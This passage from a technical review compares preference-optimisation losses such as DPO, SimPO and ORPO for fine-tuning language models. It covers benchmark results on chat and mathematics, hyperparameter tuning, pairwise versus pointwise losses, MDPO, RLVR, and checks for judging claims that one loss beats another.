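Four of the losses (DPO, SimPO, ORPO and IPO) are pairwise, meaning that they depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores. The other four (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT) are pointwise, meaning that they push the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down separately. Cal-DPO is a mixture, because its loss also contains a pairwise term.

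Gorbatovski and colleagues tried at least six values of β for each loss, usually with four learning rates. The main exception, which puts SimPO at a disadvantage, is Llama 3.1 8B, where they tried three learning rates for DPO but only one learning rate and one ratio of γ to β for SimPO.

The easiest task was summarising Reddit posts with Llama 3.2 3B. GPT-4o preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries in 91.2% of 500 cases and SimPO's in 91.6%, a difference of two summaries. Seven of the eight loss functions scored above 90%, so the task was too easy to separate them.

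The next table gives the win rates on general instructions, in per cent.

| Loss | Llama 3.2 3B, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | Llama 3.2 3B, Arena-Hard | Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval 2 (raw) | Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 5.0 | 1.4 | 10.3 | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| DPO | 11.4 | 6.8 | 26.8 | 23.7 | 19.0 |
| IPO | 11.2 | 6.8 | 28.2 | 24.4 | 19.1 |
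| SimPO | 10.6 | 6.4 | 27.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | 10.7 | 6.6 | 28.3 | 28.6 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | 10.4 | 6.0 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 17.3 |
| NCA | 10.3 | 5.1 | 23.2 | 18.7 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | 10.6 | 4.8 | 23.2 | 18.9 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | 10.6 | 5.1 | 20.8 | 16.3 | 13.5 |

On the 8B model, SimPO led DPO by 0.8 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, with a standard error of about 1.1. On the 3B model, DPO led by 0.9 points. On Arena-Hard, the 95% intervals for SimPO and DPO overlap for both models.

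In the SimPO paper's closest experiment, which started from Llama 3 8B and used the same two datasets, SimPO led DPO by 3.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 0.8 and 2.5 here. The starting models differ slightly, but better tuning of DPO is a plausible reason for the smaller lead here. The best β for DPO on the 8B model was 0.003, far below the usual default of 0.1.

Results for Mistral 7B on AlpacaEval 2 were similar. All four pairwise losses had length-controlled win rates between 22.5% and 24.5%. SimPO scored 23.1%, so it could have led DPO by at most 0.6 points, compared with 6.4 in the original SimPO experiments. On Arena-Hard, however, SimPO scored highest of all eight losses, at 22.3%, well above IPO's 15.9%.

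On the 8B model, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, with an average gap of 5.1 points. There are 70 ways to divide eight losses into two groups of four, and no other division gives a larger gap, so a random division would produce this result about 1.4% of the time. On the 3B model the gap was only 0.5 points.

Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that the pairwise form matters most and that using a reference model matters little. Their claim that no method does better than DPO after tuning slightly overstates their results. ORPO's raw win rate on the 8B model was 4.9 points above DPO's, or 2.7 standard errors. Correcting for length shrank the lead to 1.4 points, so longer answers probably account for much of it.

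### The same losses on mathematics

Gorbatovski and colleagues repeated the comparison with 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 models. They used about 53,000 preference pairs from UltraInteract, a public reasoning dataset, and measured accuracy against known answers, which avoids the biases of a judge. The averages in the table cover six benchmarks, including GSM8K and MATH-500.

| Loss | 7B, average (%) | 7B, GSM8K (%) | 7B, MATH-500 (%) | 14B, average (%) | 14B, GSM8K (%) | 14B, MATH-500 (%) |
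|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 13.4 | 22.3 | 28.8 | 19.4 | 53.4 | 31.8 |
| None (SFT only) | 22.2 | 66.8 | 36.7 | 24.0 | 71.6 | 40.1 |
| DPO | 30.2 | 83.0 | 50.1 | 32.8 | 87.3 | 54.7 |
| IPO | 30.0 | 82.4 | 48.7 | 32.3 | 86.6 | 54.2 |
| SimPO | 28.9 | 78.9 | 48.4 | 31.5 | 85.9 | 54.5 |
| ORPO | 29.7 | 83.0 | 48.8 | 32.8 | 86.9 | 55.0 |
| APO-Zero | 28.4 | 80.7 | 45.9 | 30.8 | 87.2 | 50.5 |
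| NCA | 28.6 | 79.1 | 47.2 | 30.8 | 86.9 | 50.3 |
| Cal-DPO | 29.4 | 82.7 | 46.9 | 31.0 | 87.6 | 51.2 |
| ASFT | 29.0 | 81.3 | 47.9 | 30.8 | 83.9 | 51.2 |

Both DPO and SimPO were much more accurate than the SFT model when trained on preference pairs about mathematics. This supports the view that the arithmetic losses in the SimPO paper came from its data and settings.

DPO scored about 1.3 points higher than SimPO on average at both model sizes, 7B and 14B. At 7B, roughly half of the lead came from GSM8K. At 14B, more than two-thirds came from Minerva Math, where DPO scored 23.7% and SimPO 18.2%. The scores are averages over four random seeds and vary little from seed to seed. But the seeds seem to apply only to sampling answers, not to training, so a second training run could shift the averages by more than the reported spread.

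SimPO might also have done better with a higher β, since its best value at both sizes was 20, the highest tested. That is eight to ten times the 2.0 to 2.5 that Meng and colleagues recommend for chat. The best target margin also differed widely between sizes, corresponding to a target ratio between the two answers' per-token probabilities of 2.23 at 7B and only 1.05 at 14B. A developer who uses SimPO's chat settings on a mathematics dataset without tuning is therefore likely to get a poor result. DPO needs retuning as well, since its best β was 0.1 at 7B and 0.05 at 14B, well above its best values for chat.

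The hardest benchmarks don't help in choosing between the losses. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 2.9% of problems. SFT reduced this to 0.8%, and no preference loss raised it above 1.5%.

To check that the pairwise form caused the gap between the groups, Gorbatovski and colleagues tested two more scores, each in both a pairwise and a pointwise loss. One was AlphaPO's score, and the other was the forward-KL score, which uses the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. The pairwise version did better in all four comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.4 points.

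The same test shows that a poor score can lower performance more than a pointwise loss does. At 14B, the pairwise version of the forward-KL score averaged 28.4%, 4.4 points below DPO, while the gap between the two original groups averaged only 1.5 points. The finding that the score is secondary therefore applies to the scores in DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, but not to every possible score.

### Why pairwise losses may do better

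Gorbatovski and colleagues explain the result by what happens when both scores for a prompt rise or fall together. If the chosen answer scores 3 and the rejected one 1, a pairwise loss of the form −log σ(difference) is 0.13. If both scores fall by 2, the difference is still 2, so the loss doesn't change.

ASFT's pointwise loss, with β = 1, is −log σ(chosen score) − log σ(−rejected score). It is 1.36 for the original scores and 0.63 after both fall by 2, so training can lower the loss by more than half without improving the ranking. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that a model uses part of its limited capacity for such shifts, leaving less for pairs that it still ranks wrongly.

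They tested this with very small neural networks that had to rank pairs of numbers. In one version of the data, they added the same amount to both numbers for half the prompts. Pairwise and pointwise losses were equally accurate without this addition. With it, the smallest networks did about equally badly with either loss, medium-sized ones did better with pairwise losses, and larger ones learned the task with both. This matches the language-model results, where the gap between the losses appeared with the 8B model on general instructions but not with the 3B model or on the easy summarisation task.

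The account is plausible but incomplete. It concerns fixed preference data, and Gorbatovski and colleagues say it does not automatically extend to methods that collect new pairs during training, which would include ScPO. It also doesn't distinguish SimPO from DPO, because both are pairwise and had the same loss in the small-network experiment.

### Best score and average score

The best loss for a developer can depend on how many training runs they can do. A developer who can do many wants the loss with the highest possible score, while one who can do only two or three wants a loss that does well in most settings.

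Suppose loss A scores 30 in one setting out of ten and 15 in the rest, while loss B scores 28 in every setting. With one randomly chosen setting, the expected score is 16.5 for A and 28 for B. If each run's setting is chosen independently at random, A's expected best score is 24.8 after ten runs and passes 28 only at twenty. A paper that reports each loss's best result across all settings would still rank A first.

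Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, looked at both questions. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on a dataset about safety and helpfulness. They tested it on prompts from a different dataset with similar aims, because users' questions rarely match the training data exactly. A separate reward model scored the answers.

The table shows the best run for each loss. The paper reports length-normalised DPO and SimPO results as percentage changes from DPO, and the table gives the equivalent absolute values.

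| | DPO | Length-normalised DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against the SFT model (%) | 60.7 | 62.0 | 63.7 |
| Wins against the dataset's chosen answers (%) | 77.1 | 77.7 | 79.5 |
| Average answer length (tokens) | 120 | 101 | 92 |
| KL divergence from the SFT model | 55.0 | 40.7 | 43.6 |

In a direct comparison of the best runs, SimPO beat DPO on 51.1% of prompts and lost on 47.5%, with answers that were 23% shorter. SimPO also stayed closer to the SFT model than DPO did, even though its loss has no term for that distance.

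The gap widened with more ordinary settings. Ahrabian and colleagues also compared runs at the 75th percentile, where a quarter of each loss's settings did better, and found that DPO beat SimPO on only 44.3% of prompts. Across all settings, SimPO and length-normalised DPO scored higher on average than DPO.

Such an average depends on which settings the researchers include. The DPO runs used β values from 0.01 to 0.5, and many failed to improve on the SFT model. A high β restrains DPO strongly, so dropping 0.3 and 0.5 from the search might have raised its average considerably. SimPO also had more chances of a lucky best run, because it had 24 combinations of β and γ for each learning rate, while DPO had five values of β.

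Gorbatovski and colleagues found that losses with a reference model were generally more stable and less likely to degrade in poor settings, which seems to conflict with these results. Both findings can be true. With too high a β, DPO stays near the SFT model, which is safe but brings little improvement. SimPO has no such constraint, so it improves the model in more settings but can also damage it in more.

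DPO and SimPO both performed nearly as well at their next-best settings as at their best. On Llama 3.1 8B, the three best settings averaged 26.2% for DPO and 27.0% for SimPO, each within a point of that loss's best result. ORPO's three best settings averaged 2.6 points below its best result.

The amount of SFT data also affects the choice of loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that when the starting model was fine-tuned on about 10% of UltraChat, every loss reached at least 95% of the score it achieved with the full dataset. With 1% to 5% of the data, DPO and IPO did better than the others. A reference model may therefore be worth keeping when good SFT data is very scarce.

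### SimPO and DPO as baselines in newer papers

Many papers now train with both SimPO and DPO to compare them with something else. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) studied how different methods change a model internally in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*. They trained three small models on UltraFeedback with LoRA, and GPT-5.4-mini graded the models' answers to MT-Bench.

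| Model | Before | DPO | SimPO | ORPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 4.84 | 4.70 | 4.59 | 4.70 | 4.94 | 4.69 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 6.33 | 6.45 | 6.62 | 2.12 | 6.23 | 6.36 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 7.35 | 7.39 | 7.33 | 5.41 | 7.37 | 7.35 |

DPO and SimPO scores differ by at most 0.17, and neither method consistently scores higher. With only 80 graded turns per model, such differences mean little. Most of the training barely changed the scores, so this experiment is a weak test of which loss improves a model more.

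Unsuitable settings are a more likely cause of ORPO's collapse on Llama than the ORPO score itself. In the comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues, a tuned ORPO without its SFT term was among the best losses on a larger Llama model. Testing a loss at only one setting can therefore be misleading.

Sinha and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell chosen from rejected answers using the model's internal activations. For Llama and Qwen, DPO made the probes less accurate, while SimPO left their accuracy about the same. The DPO models still scored slightly higher on MT-Bench than the models they started from. Models with similar scores can therefore have changed differently inside, but nobody has shown that this difference affects their answers.

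The baseline results of Im and colleagues, given earlier, vary more. SimPO scored higher than DPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 for two models and lower for the third, so a comparison on only one of these models could favour either method.

Comparisons with baselines call for caution because researchers who propose a new loss have a reason to tune it more carefully than the baselines. Ahrabian and colleagues describe a common practice in which researchers search widely for good settings for their own method, then compare the best version with a baseline at fixed settings. In 2024 this practice could have inflated SimPO's results relative to DPO's. SimPO is now a standard baseline itself, so newer papers may understate its performance.

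### MDPO: SimPO's loss on single steps

A wrong solution often begins with several correct steps, and a loss that rejects the whole solution also lowers the probability of those steps. Lin (2025), in *MDPO*, tries to avoid this by applying the SimPO loss to parts of a solution. Each pair gives the model the problem and the first few steps, and only the continuation differs between the chosen and rejected answers. The method uses three kinds of pair:

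- Whole solutions, one with the right final answer and one with a wrong answer.
- Continuations from the point where the reasoning goes wrong. To find it, the model completes the solution several times after each step. If three of ten completions fail after the second step and eight fail after the third, the third step is probably faulty. The chosen continuation starts again from the second step and reaches the right answer.
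- Single steps with a calculation error. GPT-4 finds the first such error and corrects it.

Lin built 30,000 pairs from the GSM8K and MATH training problems. The next table includes Step-DPO, an earlier method that applies DPO to single steps.

| Training of Qwen2 7B Instruct | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 | 54.2 |
| DPO | 81.9 | 54.6 |
| SimPO | 82.1 | 54.9 |
| Step-DPO | 82.1 | 55.1 |
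| MDPO | 83.4 | 56.5 |

SimPO scores 0.2 points higher than DPO on GSM8K and 0.3 higher on MATH, differences far too small to count as evidence for either loss. MDPO scores higher than SimPO by 1.3 points on GSM8K and 1.6 on MATH. If we treat the two sets of results as independent, the standard errors of such differences are about 1.5 points on GSM8K and 1.0 on MATH, so MDPO's improvement on MATH is likely but not certain.

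MDPO's gain over SimPO probably comes from its training pairs, because the two methods use almost the same loss. Trained on whole solutions alone, MDPO scored 82.5% on GSM8K, close to ordinary SimPO. Adding the faulty-reasoning pairs raised this to 83.2%, and the calculation pairs brought it to 83.4%. The calculation pairs helped more on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger and more awkward numbers, where training on them alone raised accuracy from 42.1% to 45.5%. DPO reached 42.6%.

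Lin does not describe how the baselines were tuned, and MDPO learned from GPT-4's corrections. The results therefore support locating errors within solutions, but they don't show that SimPO's score suits mathematics better than DPO's. The method also treats a step as faulty whenever the failure rate rises. With ten completions, a rise from three failures to four could easily happen by chance, so some of the rejected steps may be correct.

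### What developers of open models use

Developers of open models have mostly kept a reference model. The Tülu 3 team compared DPO, length-normalised DPO, SimPO and PPO, and chose length-normalised DPO for its final recipe. Limite 1B uses the same loss, and Olmo 3 also has a DPO stage. SmolLM3's developers chose anchored preference optimisation (APO), a family of losses that includes APO-Zero, because they found it more stable than DPO and it gave better results in their own tests. Their choice conflicts with the ranking by Gorbatovski and colleagues, and shows how much the best loss can depend on the model and the data.

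SimPO would also save such teams little, since they can reuse the reference model's log-probabilities across trial runs.

For reasoning, many developers now rely mainly on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program checks each sampled answer against a known result or runs a set of tests, and rewards correct answers. GRPO compares each solution's reward with the average for the same problem. If two of eight solutions are right, and right solutions earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.25. Each right solution is then 0.75 above the average and each wrong one 0.25 below it. GRPO usually rescales these differences, then makes the right solutions more probable and the wrong ones less so. The updated model then generates new solutions.

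A preference loss can use the same eight solutions, which contain twelve possible pairs of a right and a wrong solution, but the pairs stay fixed until the next round. Once the model has stopped making a particular mistake, further training against that mistake teaches it little. RLVR keeps sampling the mistakes that the current model makes, but it takes more computing because it generates long solutions throughout training.

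Preference losses are still useful where RLVR has no useful reward signal. No program can check whether a letter has the right tone or an explanation is clear, but a person or a model can compare two versions. RLVR also gets no signal from a problem when every sampled solution fails, because all the rewards are equal. Preference training can still use that problem if the pair includes a correct solution from a person or a stronger model, as some of IRPO's pairs did.

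The two methods also work in sequence. Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and Limite 1B all place a preference stage before reinforcement learning.

### Judging a claim that one loss beats another

Five checks cover most of the weaknesses in these comparisons.

1. Compare how many settings the researchers tried for each loss, and look at where the best ones lie. A best value at the edge of the range, like SimPO's β of 20 on mathematics, means that the search may have missed a better one.
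2. Make sure that both losses used the same starting model, prompts, answers and labels. MDPO's step-by-step pairs fail this test as evidence about the loss, however useful they are in practice.
3. Look for repeated training runs. If retraining with a new seed typically moves a score by one point, a two-point lead needs two runs of each loss to reach two standard errors, and a one-point lead needs eight. The error bars on most benchmark scores cover only the choice of test prompts.
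4. Look for average answer lengths beside the win rates. ORPO's lead over DPO on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 4.9 points to 1.4 after the correction for length.
5. Look for at least one test outside chat with known answers, such as GSM8K, and for the score before preference training. A loss that wins on AlpacaEval 2 while arithmetic falls by ten points may simply have changed the model more, and a lower learning rate could reverse the ranking.
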